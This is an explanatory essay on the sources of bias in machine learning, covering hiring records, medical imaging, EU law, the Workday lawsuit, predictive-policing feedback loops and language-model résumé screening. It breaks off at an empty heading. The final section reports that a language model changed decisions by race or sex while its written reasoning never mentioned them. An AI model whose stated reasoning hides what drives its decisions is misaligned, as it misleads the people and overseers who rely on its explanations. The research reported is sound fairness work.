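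A company can also change its goal, for example by asking who could do the job after three months of training. The college's past decisions would probably have less influence on the answer. But the company's old records don't show how people it never trained would have done. To find out, it would have to hire and train some of them, much as the exploring algorithm uses interviews to learn about unfamiliar applicants.

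Some of these choices conflict with the remedies for bad labels. A rubric that ignores gender keeps prejudice out, but Isley and colleagues acknowledge that it also prevents a university from considering gender to make up for past exclusion. A team that wrongly diagnoses measurement bias may therefore adopt a remedy that rules out the one it needs.

Sometimes the best choice is not to use the system. Suresh and Guttag suggest that a team consider where a change is necessary and how feasible it is before deciding whether to deploy. If a company has only its managers' prejudiced ratings and no way to get better ones, it has little basis for an automated score. Abandoning the model leaves hiring decisions with the same managers, so the company would still have to change how they assess women.

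## Can anyone tell from the data which source is at work?

A company has to know what went wrong before it can choose a remedy, and it usually can't tell from its own hiring file. In the example of the invented laboratory company, exclusion from training, missing files and unfair ratings each led to the same 60 suitable women out of 240, so a statistician with only that file could not tell which had happened.

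### One equation, three unknowns

Let p be the share of women applicants who are truly suitable. Let k be how likely a suitable woman's file is to survive, relative to an unsuitable woman's, so that k is 1 if both are equally likely to go missing. Let m be the share of suitable women on file whom the managers mark down. If managers never make the opposite mistake, the share of women recorded as suitable is

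q = (1 − m) × pk / (pk + 1 − p)

The company can read q from its file. It can't read p, k or m.

| History | p | k | m | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion from training | 25% | 1 | 0 | 25% |
| Missing files | 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 25% |
| Unfair ratings | 40% | 1 | 37.5% | 25% |
| Some missing files, some unfair ratings | 40% | 0.75 | 25% | 25% |

Infinitely many other combinations of p, k and m fit equally well. Recording more features does not help much, because each kind of applicant then has its own equation, with its own p, k and m. Statistics computed from the file alone, such as Ceccon and colleagues' bias profile, have the same limitation.

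An assumption can sometimes supply the missing information. Suppose some of the women have done the same job elsewhere for ten years, so the company is sure they are suitable. For them p is 1, and the equation becomes q = 1 − m. If the managers rated 37.5% of these women unsuitable, those ratings are wrong and m is 37.5% for this group. But that figure applies to the other women only if managers are as unfair to veterans as to beginners, which the company can't confirm from the file.

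### The same scans, opposite advice

*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) argues, in the context of medical images, that someone could construct two causal accounts that fit any training dataset equally well, one under which a given model is appropriate and one under which it is not. The argument comes from *No Fair Lunch* (Jones, Castro and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024.

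Both papers divide what a scan shows into signs of disease and signs of the patient's group, such as skin pigment or the quirks of a particular hospital's scanner. They call a dataset unbiased if the signs of group add nothing to a prediction of the label once the signs of disease are known. Three kinds of disparity break this rule:

- **Prevalence.** The disease is more common in one group, or seems to be because of who is in the data.
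- **Presentation.** The same disease looks different in different groups. If doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later, the disease will look more advanced there.
- **Annotation.** Similar patients in different groups get different labels. This could happen if a language model produced the labels from radiologists' reports and read English better than Spanish.

These kinds of disparity only partly match Suresh and Guttag's kinds of bias. An unfair annotation disparity is measurement bias in the label. A prevalence disparity can be historical bias or representation bias, because unjust differences in health and unequal access to clinics both make recorded disease rates uneven. A presentation disparity may come from faulty measurement or from natural differences in anatomy.

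Any of the three can be legitimate. Jones and colleagues suggest imagining the model in an unbiased setting and asking whether the link between group and label would remain. In brain scans, age is linked to Alzheimer's disease because older people are at greater risk, and a model should use that link. In photographs of skin lesions, race may be linked to biopsy results only because some patients have worse access to a dermatologist. Jones and colleagues treat these two cases as impossible to tell apart from the data alone.

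An invented example shows how much the source of the bias matters. In a skin clinic's records, biopsies found disease in 10% of patients from group A and 30% of patients from group B. A new patient from group B has a mark that is three times as common in people with the disease as in people without it, so this patient's odds of disease are three times those of group B as a whole.

| | Group B has more disease | Healthy people in group B rarely reach the clinic |
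|---|---|---|
| True rate in group B | 30% | 10% |
| The patient's true chance of disease | 56% | 25% |
| Estimate from a model that uses group | 56% | 56% |
| Estimate after reweighting group B's records to a 10% rate | 25% | 25% |

The clinic's file is identical in both columns. Reweighting corrects the estimate if healthy people are missing from the file, but if one group really does have more disease, reweighting leads doctors to miss cases in that group.

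The clinic can't settle the matter by testing both models on held-out records, because the model that uses group would do better in either case. Jones and Glocker prove a more general result: when the test cases come from the same source as the training cases, a method that hides group from a model makes its predictions worse if it removes information the model would have used. They think this explains why earlier comparisons of such methods on standard benchmarks found no consistent benefit.

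Software can help with the search but needs the same outside knowledge. *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau, Youngmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that finds the subgroups in which a gap is widest and the factors that contribute to it, but the user has to supply a diagram of what causes what. The paper mentions graduate admissions at Berkeley, where the totals suggested bias against women but differences between departments produced the gap. A program could find that pattern but could not determine whether something unjust had steered women towards some departments.

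### Evidence that separates the sources

**Independent re-labelling** means having new experts rate the files without seeing the old ratings, and preferably without seeing names. If they find 40% of the women suitable instead of 25%, the managers' ratings were biased. A random sample of 100 files would give an estimate within about ten percentage points, just enough to distinguish the two figures. Jones and colleagues suggest consistent re-labelling where they suspect an annotation disparity, because without it there is no reliable standard to test a model against. But re-labelling can't show who is missing from the data or why fewer women are qualified, and the new experts will repeat any prejudice they share with the managers.

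**Matched applications** are pairs that differ only in a protected attribute, such as a man's name on one and a woman's on the other. The company should send them to the managers, because the managers produced the labels. Running the pairs through a trained model, as Collier in effect did at St George's, can reveal a penalty but not its cause. If managers rate the woman's version lower, they are holding her sex against her, which is measurement bias. The method doesn't detect historical bias, missing files or some prejudice in the ratings. For example, if managers reject everyone with a career break and both versions include one, both will get the same rating, even though far more women than men have breaks. The method also tests today's managers, who may not be the ones who rated the old files.

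**Outcomes for people chosen at random** are the most informative evidence and the hardest to get. The company could give a paid trial to a random sample of applicants, regardless of their ratings, and have someone independent assess their work. Whose performance gets recorded would then depend on chance, so the trial could reveal both unfair ratings and missing files. To detect missing files, the company has to sample from everyone who applied, because sampling only from the surviving files would give the same distorted 25%. The trial can't cover women who never applied, and if the old managers judge the work, their prejudice will affect the results again.

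Few hospitals could give or withhold treatment at random, and few employers would want to hire at random. But sometimes an institution has run a partial experiment by accident. At the company Li and colleagues studied, for example, some borderline applicants got an interview only because they happened to be assigned to a lenient recruiter.

**Learning curves**, like those Chen and colleagues used, require no new evidence. If a group's error rate is still falling when its records run out, the group has too few records, which is one form of representation bias. If the curve has levelled off, more of the same records won't help. A learning curve can't detect systematically missing people or bad labels, because a model that perfectly learns a prejudice in the data will still show a low error rate.

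**Records of how the data were made** are the easiest evidence to get, if someone kept them. Comparing a log of 300 applications with the 240 files on hand immediately shows that 60 are missing. A note that one factory gets daily inspections and another weekly ones points to measurement bias. But logs seldom record a manager's prejudice, so the useful papers on historical bias are probably elsewhere, such as in the college's archive. Records of how the data were made also tend to show where a fault could be, but not how big it is.

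Here is what each method would find at the laboratory company.

| Evidence | Exclusion from training | Missing files | Unfair ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ratings of the files | 25% of women suitable | 25% | 40% |
| Managers' ratings of matched applications | Same for men and women | Same for men and women | Lower for women |
| Trial of random applicants | 25% of women suitable | 40% | 40% |
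| Learning curve | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |
| Company records | Nothing missing | 300 applications, 240 files | Nothing missing |

Together, the new ratings and the random trial can distinguish all three histories, and even a mixture of them, because they supply every unknown in the equation. Suppose 40% of women in the trial prove suitable, 33% of women in the surviving files are suitable by the new ratings, and the managers had recorded 25% of those same women as suitable. Since 25 is about three quarters of 33, the managers marked down about one suitable woman in four. The fall from 40% to 33% means that a suitable woman's file was about three quarters as likely to survive as an unsuitable woman's.

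If the trial result is 25%, fewer women really are suitable. Further testing of applicants won't show whether that is unjust, so someone has to find out what the college did and judge it.

### Tumour outlines and age

Evidence of this sort is rare, so researchers have to look for datasets that happen to contain it. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* examines why models that outline tumours tend to do worse on younger patients. It uses MRI scans of 1,506 breast cancer patients, with two outlines of each tumour, one by experts and one by an automated program.

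The researchers scored each model by how much its outlines overlapped with the experts', with 1 being a perfect match. With 349 patients from each of three age groups and the experts' outlines as labels, a model scored 0.730 for patients aged 40 or under and 0.770 for those aged 55 or over. The researchers then changed one thing at a time.

| Change to the training data | Gap between best and worst age group |
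|---|---|
| None | 0.040 |
| Some younger patients' outlines replaced with automated ones | 0.042 |
| Some older patients' outlines replaced with automated ones | 0.057 |
| Same number of easy and hard cases at every age | 0.036 |
| Everyone's outlines replaced with automated ones | 0.066 |

They concluded that neither label quality nor the number of hard cases explained the original gap, and that younger patients' tumours are intrinsically harder to outline. Those tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size.

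The test of label quality was weak. The partial replacements affected only cases where two experts had rated the automated outline as good and it closely matched the hand-drawn one. Swapping one good outline for another should change very little, so a stable gap is weak evidence about the effect of bad outlines. The gap also wasn't very stable. Replacing the older patients' outlines widened it by 0.017, about two thirds of the increase from replacing everyone's, and oddly did so mostly by raising the older patients' scores. This may be chance, since the study used a single random seed and reports no margin of error for these changes. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores puts the original gap at 0.04, give or take 0.03.

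The experiments also rely on the experts' outlines being correct. Younger women tend to have denser breast tissue, which can hide the edge of a tumour from radiologists as well as computers. The paper raises the possibility that hand-drawn outlines are less accurate for younger patients, but none of its experiments could detect this, though a second panel of radiologists might have. It is plausible that younger patients' cases are "intrinsically harder", which would be a presentation disparity, but the researchers reached that explanation mainly by elimination.

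Their finding about testing is more solid. When they scored the original model against the automated outlines instead of the experts', the apparent gap rose from 0.040 to 0.056, even though the model hadn't changed.

### What European law asks of developers

In hiring, several parties each hold part of the evidence. The software company has the model and probably its training data. The employer knows who applied, who withdrew and which hires did well, but a rejected applicant knows only the decision.

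The European Union's AI Act requires the *provider* of a "high-risk" system, usually the company that develops it, to look for bias. High-risk systems include software for filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text.

Article 10 requires providers to manage their training, validation and testing data in ways that cover, among other things:

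- where the data came from and how the provider collected, labelled and cleaned them;
- the assumptions made about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent";
- whether the data are available, plentiful and suitable enough;
- possible biases that could harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs;
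- measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. These requirements partly address all three sources of bias. Representativeness concerns sampling, and a provider that has to write down what a manager's rating is supposed to measure may notice that it measures the manager's opinion. Historical bias is harder to address this way, because accurate records of an unequal society could meet the standards of representativeness and accuracy, but a provider may still find it when carrying out the duty to look for biases that lead to discrimination.

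Article 10 does not prescribe a particular test or require a provider to establish which source is at work. A conscientious provider could have new experts rate a sample of files, but a less conscientious one could check only that the data include enough women.

The tests also require data on who belongs to which group. A new Article 4a, which replaces an earlier provision in Article 10, lets providers process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, if no other data would suffice. They must delete the data afterwards and may not share them with other parties, which seems to rule out access for independent researchers. Employers and others who use high-risk systems now have the same permission, but it doesn't oblige them to check for bias. Providers must also document where their data came from and how they labelled them, but that documentation is for regulators and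 official assessors, not for applicants.

These duties do not apply to hiring systems yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending law postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Article 10 will now apply to hiring systems from 2 December 2027 and to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

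### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known challenge to hiring software in the United States came from a job applicant, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, who sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used its tools and got none of them. Some rejections came within hours, according to Dayton's BIN 1340, which relays Reuters reporting in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026). The plaintiffs point out that his résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which could act as a proxy for race. They also allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff and so reproduces their biases. Workday disputes this.

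A run of rejections is weak evidence of bias by itself, so the plaintiffs need figures for whole groups to show bias. They say that employers received over 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about 7.6 per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, about one in 2,700 people who applied 100 times would be rejected every time. If the chance were 1.1%, the share of applicants who received offers at the company Li and colleagues studied, it would happen to one in three.

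The case has nevertheless survived several attempts to end it. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley claims Workday may be liable as the employers' "agent", not as his prospective employer. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim.

On 22 June 2026 she ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. They could do so even on behalf of people outside California who had applied for jobs in other states and countries. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), she also allowed a claim that the software screens people out based on signs of disability, such as gaps in their employment history. This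 is the career-break problem in a real lawsuit, and a test that changes only the protected attribute on an application would miss it. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says its tools consider only job qualifications and that the claims are false.

In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the group suing over age, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filings, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over contain no ages. If so, three years of litigation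 have not produced the most basic figure an audit needs. The judge has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is on 9 March 2027.

One of Workday's arguments is that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This isn't a useful test for bias, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever the software did. A useful test would include all applicants and measure whether the gap in success between older and younger people, or between Black and white people, was wider at the 112 employers than at the others. Even that could mislead if employers that switch on such features differ in other ways.

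### Liability without a diagnosis

Lin rejected the claims that Workday meant to discriminate, but let the case proceed on a theory of *disparate impact*. Under this theory, an apparently neutral practice can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group. The plaintiffs have to connect the practice to the unequal outcome, but they don't have to explain how the practice came to have that effect.

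If the laboratory company's model repeats the ratings, and the company interviews everyone on file whom the model marks as suitable, the company will interview 40% of the men and 25% of the women. The women's rate is 62.5% of the men's, well below the 80% that American regulators have long used as a rule of thumb for adverse impact. That ratio is the same whether the college excluded women, suitable women's files disappeared or the managers were unfair.

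The source matters again when the employer defends itself. Under Title VII, the main federal law against employment discrimination, an employer can justify a practice with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the college's exclusion explains the gap, the company could show that its ratings accurately identify who can do the work, and it might win, although the plaintiffs could still propose a less discriminatory alternative. If the managers marked women down, the company would need evidence other than the ratings to defend them, and a fair test of how well the rejected women do the job would count against it.

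## Does bias also enter after the data are collected?

Even if the laboratory company's files were complete and its managers' ratings fair, its model could treat women worse than necessary, because people also choose the type of model, train it, test it and decide how managers will use the scores. Suresh and Guttag place four sources of bias at these later steps: aggregation, learning, evaluation and deployment bias.

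### One model for groups that differ

Aggregation bias comes from fitting a single model to groups in which the same input means different things. An example in the 2019 version of the framework is HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Some research suggests that people from different ethnic groups can get different results at the same level of blood sugar.

Suppose a test reading of 6.5 or higher indicates diabetes in group A, while in group B the threshold is 6.9. If nearly all the training data come from group A, a model with one cut-off will put it near 6.5 and wrongly diagnose diabetes in people in group B who score between 6.5 and 6.9. If the groups are equal in size, the cut-off may end up near 6.7. The model will then miss some diabetics in group A and still wrongly diagnose some people in group B. More records won't help, because no single cut-off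 suits both groups.

The obvious remedy is to let the model treat the groups differently. Using a separate model for each group can increase errors, as Chen and colleagues found for both groups when they split their data. Suresh and Guttag therefore suggest methods that train on data from all groups but allow for differences between them. They doubt that making predictions independent of group would help.

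One could also call the HbA1c problem measurement bias, since the test is a proxy for blood sugar and works differently in the two groups. The framework's own example of aggregation bias is harder to describe as measurement bias. In the Chicago tweets mentioned earlier, certain emojis and hashtags have local meanings that a model trained on all of Twitter would miss.

### Rare cases lose most

Learning bias can arise when engineers compress a neural network to save memory, for example by *pruning*, which removes the connections that seem to matter least. With less capacity, the network loses more information about rare features than about common ones.

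Average accuracy can almost completely hide a loss of accuracy on rare cases. Suppose a model reads 10,000 X-rays, of which 100 show an unusual anatomy, and gets 95% of each kind right. If pruning cuts its accuracy on the unusual ones to 60% and doesn't affect the rest, its overall accuracy falls only from 95% to about 94.7%. An engineer might reasonably accept that drop in exchange for a much smaller model.

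Training for privacy can have the same effect. *Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's record can influence a model, usually by capping each record's effect and adding random noise. The model can still learn a pattern that thousands of records share, but the noise can obscure one that appears in only a few. Suresh and Guttag cite experiments in which such training reduced accuracy most on under-represented data.

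More records of the rare group could prevent some of this loss, so learning bias often depends on representation bias. But the engineer's choice can turn a small gap into a large one, and a better choice can make the model fairer. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, cite two studies in which adjusting a model's training settings did this without reducing its accuracy.

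### A test that leaves people out

Evaluation bias leads people to choose, release or trust the wrong model, though it does not change any model's predictions. Here are two invented programs that analyse faces.

| | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B | Benchmark with 4% from group B | Actual users, 20% from group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 96% | 70% | 95.0% | 90.8% |
| Program 2 | 95% | 90% | 94.8% | 94.0% |

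A company that relies on the benchmark will pick Program 1, which is worse for its users. In a similar real case, commercial face software's failures on darker-skinned women barely affected its scores on benchmarks that included few of them. A popular benchmark can do more damage than one bad test set, because many developers adjust their models to score well on it.

Developers can report results for each group separately or build a benchmark that better matches the users. They also have to decide which errors to report, because the people who use a system and the people it scores may worry about different errors, as the lender and the loan applicants did.

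### Risk scores and prison sentences

Judges can use risk scores, such as those from COMPAS, to help decide whether to release someone before trial. Some courts have also used these scores to help set the length of a sentence. This is deployment bias, because the scores were not built for that purpose.

A sentence normally depends on how serious the crime was and how much the offender is to blame, and a risk score measures neither. Youth, for example, tends to raise the risk of reoffending, but courts often treat it as a reason for leniency. Even a perfectly accurate score could lengthen a young offender's sentence because of a trait that should count in their favor. The legal scholar Erin Collins, whom Suresh and Guttag cite, warned in 2018 that using risk scores in sentencing can justify longer imprisonment on the basis of personal characteristics.

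People may also trust a score too much, or notice it only when it confirms what they already think. Evidence is mixed on whether human judgement helps or harms. Black and colleagues describe experiments in which online workers who saw an algorithm's predictions made less accurate decisions than the algorithm alone, and showed racial bias in how they used the predictions. But child welfare staff who used an algorithm to help screen calls reduced the gap between the shares of Black and white children they referred for investigation.

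### When a forecast creates its own evidence

A system's decisions also help determine what data the next version learns from. For example, a factory that records more errors at the site it inspects daily may send even more inspectors there and find even more errors.

Predictive policing is the best-studied case. The American company PredPol sold software that forecast where crime would occur, using a model borrowed from the study of earthquake aftershocks. The predicted rate in area r at time t is

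λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μᵣ is the area's background rate, and each incident recorded at an earlier time tᵢ adds a boost that fades. θ sets the boost's size, and ω sets how fast it fades. The formula's only evidence is recorded incidents, so a crime that nobody records has no effect on the forecast.

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated where people used drugs by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly, but police had recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. When the researchers ran the algorithm for every day of 2011, it would have sent patrols mostly to places already over-represented in the police records.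 It would also have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar.

This first test involved no feedback, so the unequal targeting came from the old records. In a second test, the researchers assumed that police would find 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and fed those extra crimes back into it. The software then estimated an increasingly high probability that crime was concentrated in the places it had already chosen. Lum and Isaac conclude that such software is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

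### Two areas with equal crime

A simple calculation shows why new records do not necessarily correct old ones. Suppose areas A and B have equal crime, but past policing has left 60 records from A and 40 from B. The police send out 100 patrols a month, and each records one crime wherever it goes. The table shows area A's share of all records under three policies.

| | Patrols in proportion to records | All patrols to the area with more records | In proportion, with a correction |
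|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 1 month | 60% | 80% | 57% |
| After 2 months | 60% | 87% | 55% |
| After 3 months | 60% | 90% | 54% |
| After 12 months | 60% | 97% | 51% |

Nobody makes a false record under either policy. Under the first, 60 patrols find 60 crimes in A and 40 patrols find 40 in B, so the new records seem to confirm the forecast. Under the second, the new data include no crimes from B.

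The correction comes from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017). If 60% of patrols go to A and 40% go to B, the system discards 60% of the crimes they find in A and 40% of those they find in B. In the first month it keeps 24 of the 60 new records from A and 24 of the 40 from B, which correctly suggests that the areas are alike.

Ensign and colleagues analysed the problem using an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two areas, A and B. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where the only officer will go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if the officer finds a crime. When the two areas have equal crime, the long-run share of patrols in each is random and follows a beta distribution set by the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely.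 If it starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B, A's share will usually end up between 50% and 70%. Running the process for longer doesn't reveal that the areas have equal crime.

The urn model exaggerates even slight differences in crime rates. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other, almost all patrols eventually go to the second, although allocating them in proportion to crime would send only 52% there.

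Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people can report a crime in an area that police rarely visit. Suppose residents' reports and officers' own discoveries both reflect the true crime rates and count equally. If a is the lower rate and b the higher, the area with less crime ends up with a share of

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − κa/(a + b)], where κ = (a + b)/(b − a)

In the two Oakland areas with the most police records, the estimated rates were 2.82 and 3.69 drug incidents a day, so the second area should get 57% of the patrols. This formula gives it 60%, whereas counting only the incidents that officers discover would give it 100%. The remaining error is small here, but that result assumes residents of every area report crime equally well.

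The correction also worked in simulations of PredPol itself. It brought the forecasts close to the estimated crime rates, though the forecasts still varied a lot from run to run. Ensign and colleagues warn that it might fail if the chance of discovering or reporting a crime differs between areas.

### How well this describes real policing

PredPol replied that it did not forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a fair reason not to treat the Oakland results as a record of what PredPol did. It also suggests that the company recognised the danger of selective enforcement. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* explains that the Oakland data were a version of the police department's crime reports, which Lum and Isaac had described in simplified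 terms for a general audience.

PredPol's founders later studied its use in Los Angeles and reported that the arrest rate for people of colour was about the same whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots, according to The Markup (2021). This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts in the short run. But analysts often work from the same records, and the study did not cover the effects of long-term use.

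*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with ordinary hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many recent crimes. The study simulated 300 days in Baltimore under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting rates. Both approaches produced feedback loops. PredPol detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in police presence in five. But its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

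In some settings the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods rather than Black ones. A loop can reinforce whatever imbalance it starts from, so Oakland's result may not hold in other cities. The Baltimore study is also limited because it treats crimes known to the police as an accurate record of crime.

### Is bias a "data problem"?

In June 2020 a program turned a pixelated photograph of Barack Obama into a picture of a white man. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, wrote on Twitter that machine-learning systems are biased when their data are biased. He blamed the mostly white faces in the training photographs and said that the same system trained on people from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, co-author of the *Gender Shades* study, replied that the harms of machine learning cannot be reduced to biased datasets.

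LeCun was probably right about what different photographs would do to that program. But many faces fit the same few pixels, and a program that returns only the most typical one could show Obama as white even if its training photographs exactly matched the American population. A designer could avoid this by having the program show several possible faces, or by not building a tool that invents missing facial details.

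Suresh and Guttag mention the remark in their introduction and object that it treats data as a fixed object, separate from the people and decisions that produced it. In a 2021 article on the idea that bias is a data problem, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker raised a different objection, that model design can also amplify harm, as pruning and privacy training do. A developer who can't get better data can therefore still choose a better design.

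In 2019, Andrew Selbst and colleagues made a broader criticism, describing a "framing trap" in which developers look for fairness inside the model when the outcome depends on a whole social system. For example, a team might show that a risk score has equal error rates for Black and white defendants but never check whether judges follow the score more often for one group, which better data for the model would not reveal.

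People who label data also get some of the blame for bias, and *Policy advice and best practices on bias and fairness in AI* (Alvarez et al., 2024) argues that this is often unfair. It notes that annotators may have low pay, close surveillance and little chance to question their instructions, which can force them to fit complicated opinions into rigid categories. The bias may therefore come from whoever wrote the instructions. The tweet experiment supports this, since annotators judged tweets differently after learning the writer's likely dialect. In the framework's terms this is still measurement bias, but the remedy is to rewrite the task rather than replace the annotators.

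There are also good arguments for concentrating on data. In the Oakland simulation, the software did what its designers intended with the records it had, and any method that relied on those records would have produced a similar error. In a 2021 simulation of Bogotá, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova likewise found that two different forecasting models predicted too few hot spots in districts where victims seldom report crime (summarised by Semsar and colleagues).

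Chapman and colleagues took the opposite view in 2022, blaming the model after PredPol's algorithm produced hot spots from crimes they had scattered at random. But Semsar and colleagues note that the hot spots disappeared when Chapman's team removed the feedback, which changed the data but not the model. The fault seems to lie in using each forecast to decide where to look for the next crimes, which someone checking the records or the formula for bias could miss.

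The boundary between data bias and design bias depends partly on definitions. *The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) counts the choice of features as a source of design bias, while Suresh and Guttag include it under measurement bias. But under any definition, some harms can occur without faulty data. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, gives the example of a route planner that improves traffic across a city but takes passing customers away from shops in one neighbourhood. This could happen even if the planner's maps and traffic counts were all correct.

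These criticisms apply more to the slogan than to the framework, which covers a system's whole life, lets its categories overlap and describes the process as a cycle. If a bias enters wherever doing the work differently would have reduced the harm, Obama's white face can come from both the photographs and the program. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophy paper, points out that who is responsible is a separate question. A developer may be responsible for using bad records that somebody else made.

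### What researchers have and have not studied

Knowing the stages at which bias can enter does not make its source easy to find. Black and colleagues gave 37 students, all with some training in machine learning, a 45-minute lecture on how bias can enter at each stage. The students then chose an application and tried to explain a harm. Several groups named "biased data" as the cause and more comprehensive data collection as the remedy. One group said a child welfare tool harmed Black families because it had only three racial categories, although it is unclear how that would cause the harm.

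The researchers also collected about 1,000 papers on fairness, mostly from 2018 to 2022, to look for tools that could help. About 300 dealt with a cause of unfairness at a particular stage. Most of the effort went into statistical modelling, especially methods for changing a model's results. Only 17% of the 300 offered a way to measure whether a particular choice would lead to unfairness. The researchers found little on whether to build a system at all, how to turn a real problem into a prediction task, or what happens after deployment.

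Those neglected choices can matter a great deal. When researchers modelled which American taxpayers to audit, a model that predicted the amount of unpaid tax selected very different people from one that predicted whether the amount exceeded a threshold. Black and colleagues cite medical research in which different ways of filling in blank entries gave similar overall accuracy but different gaps between groups.

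A case involving the lender Upstart shows how a lack of tools can hinder efforts to make a model fairer. In 2020 Upstart agreed to an outside investigation of possible racial discrimination in its lending model. The investigators tried different combinations of features and found a model that was less discriminatory but somewhat less accurate. By the time they finished, Upstart had updated its model. Black and colleagues think that tools for examining the other stages of model development might have led to a better model sooner.

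They also found few studies of how faults and remedies interact. One of them showed that a sampling method meant to correct under-representation can make a model less fair when the labels are biased.

Some later work fills parts of these gaps. Ceccon and colleagues' bias profile is meant to measure faults in data before they cause harm, and Stanley and colleagues showed how false labels can interact with the choice of a cut-off. Semsar and colleagues compared a system with the practice it would replace and included the police response in the test. All three groups worked with existing datasets or simulations, but Black and colleagues also want researchers to try their methods inside organisations that build and use such systems.

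## Where does bias enter when a language model screens applicants?

An employer with no usable hiring records can still automate its screening by giving a résumé and a job description to a general-purpose language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, and asking whether to interview the applicant. At the laboratory company, such a model would have no access to the managers' ratings, so any bias in its answers would have to come from another source.

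Developers build language models in stages. They collect a huge amount of text, filter out the parts they don't want, and train a model to predict the next word in the rest. This stage, *pretraining*, produces a *base model*, which can continue a text but is poor at following instructions. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on examples of good answers. They usually also have people compare pairs of answers, and make the model more likely to give the kind people preferred. To screen applicants, the employer adds a prompt, and a recruiter reads the model's output.

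| Stage | How bias can enter | Type of bias |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | It accurately describes unequal careers | Historical |
| | It says little about some groups | Representation |
| | It exaggerates differences between groups | Measurement |
| Filtering | The filter discards more harmless text about some groups | Representation |
| Post-training | Few examples concern some groups | Representation |
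| | Raters' approval is a poor proxy for sound judgement of applicants | Measurement |
| Prompt and job description | The wording is a poor proxy for what the job requires | Measurement |
| Recruiter | People follow advice they should question | Deployment, or measurement if their decisions become labels for a later model |

### Realistic job details

Researchers usually test these models with matched applications that differ only in signs of race or sex. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, did this with real résumés from information technology workers. Every prompt included an instruction not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little besides that instruction and the résumé, the gaps between groups were close to zero, as earlier studies had found.

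The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. When given Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White ones. For Mistral Small 24B, a model that anyone can download, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. Every gap that appeared favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

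The gap disappeared when the commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it returned when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed only the candidate's race or sex. Its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading the explanations would not have revealed the problem.

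Removing names from the résumés did not solve the problem, because a college can reveal race. The models favoured anonymous candidates in a Howard or Morehouse alumni group over those in one from Georgetown or Emory. Howard and Morehouse are historically Black colleges. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, also lists Morehouse on his résumé.

### Newer models and a wider range of jobs

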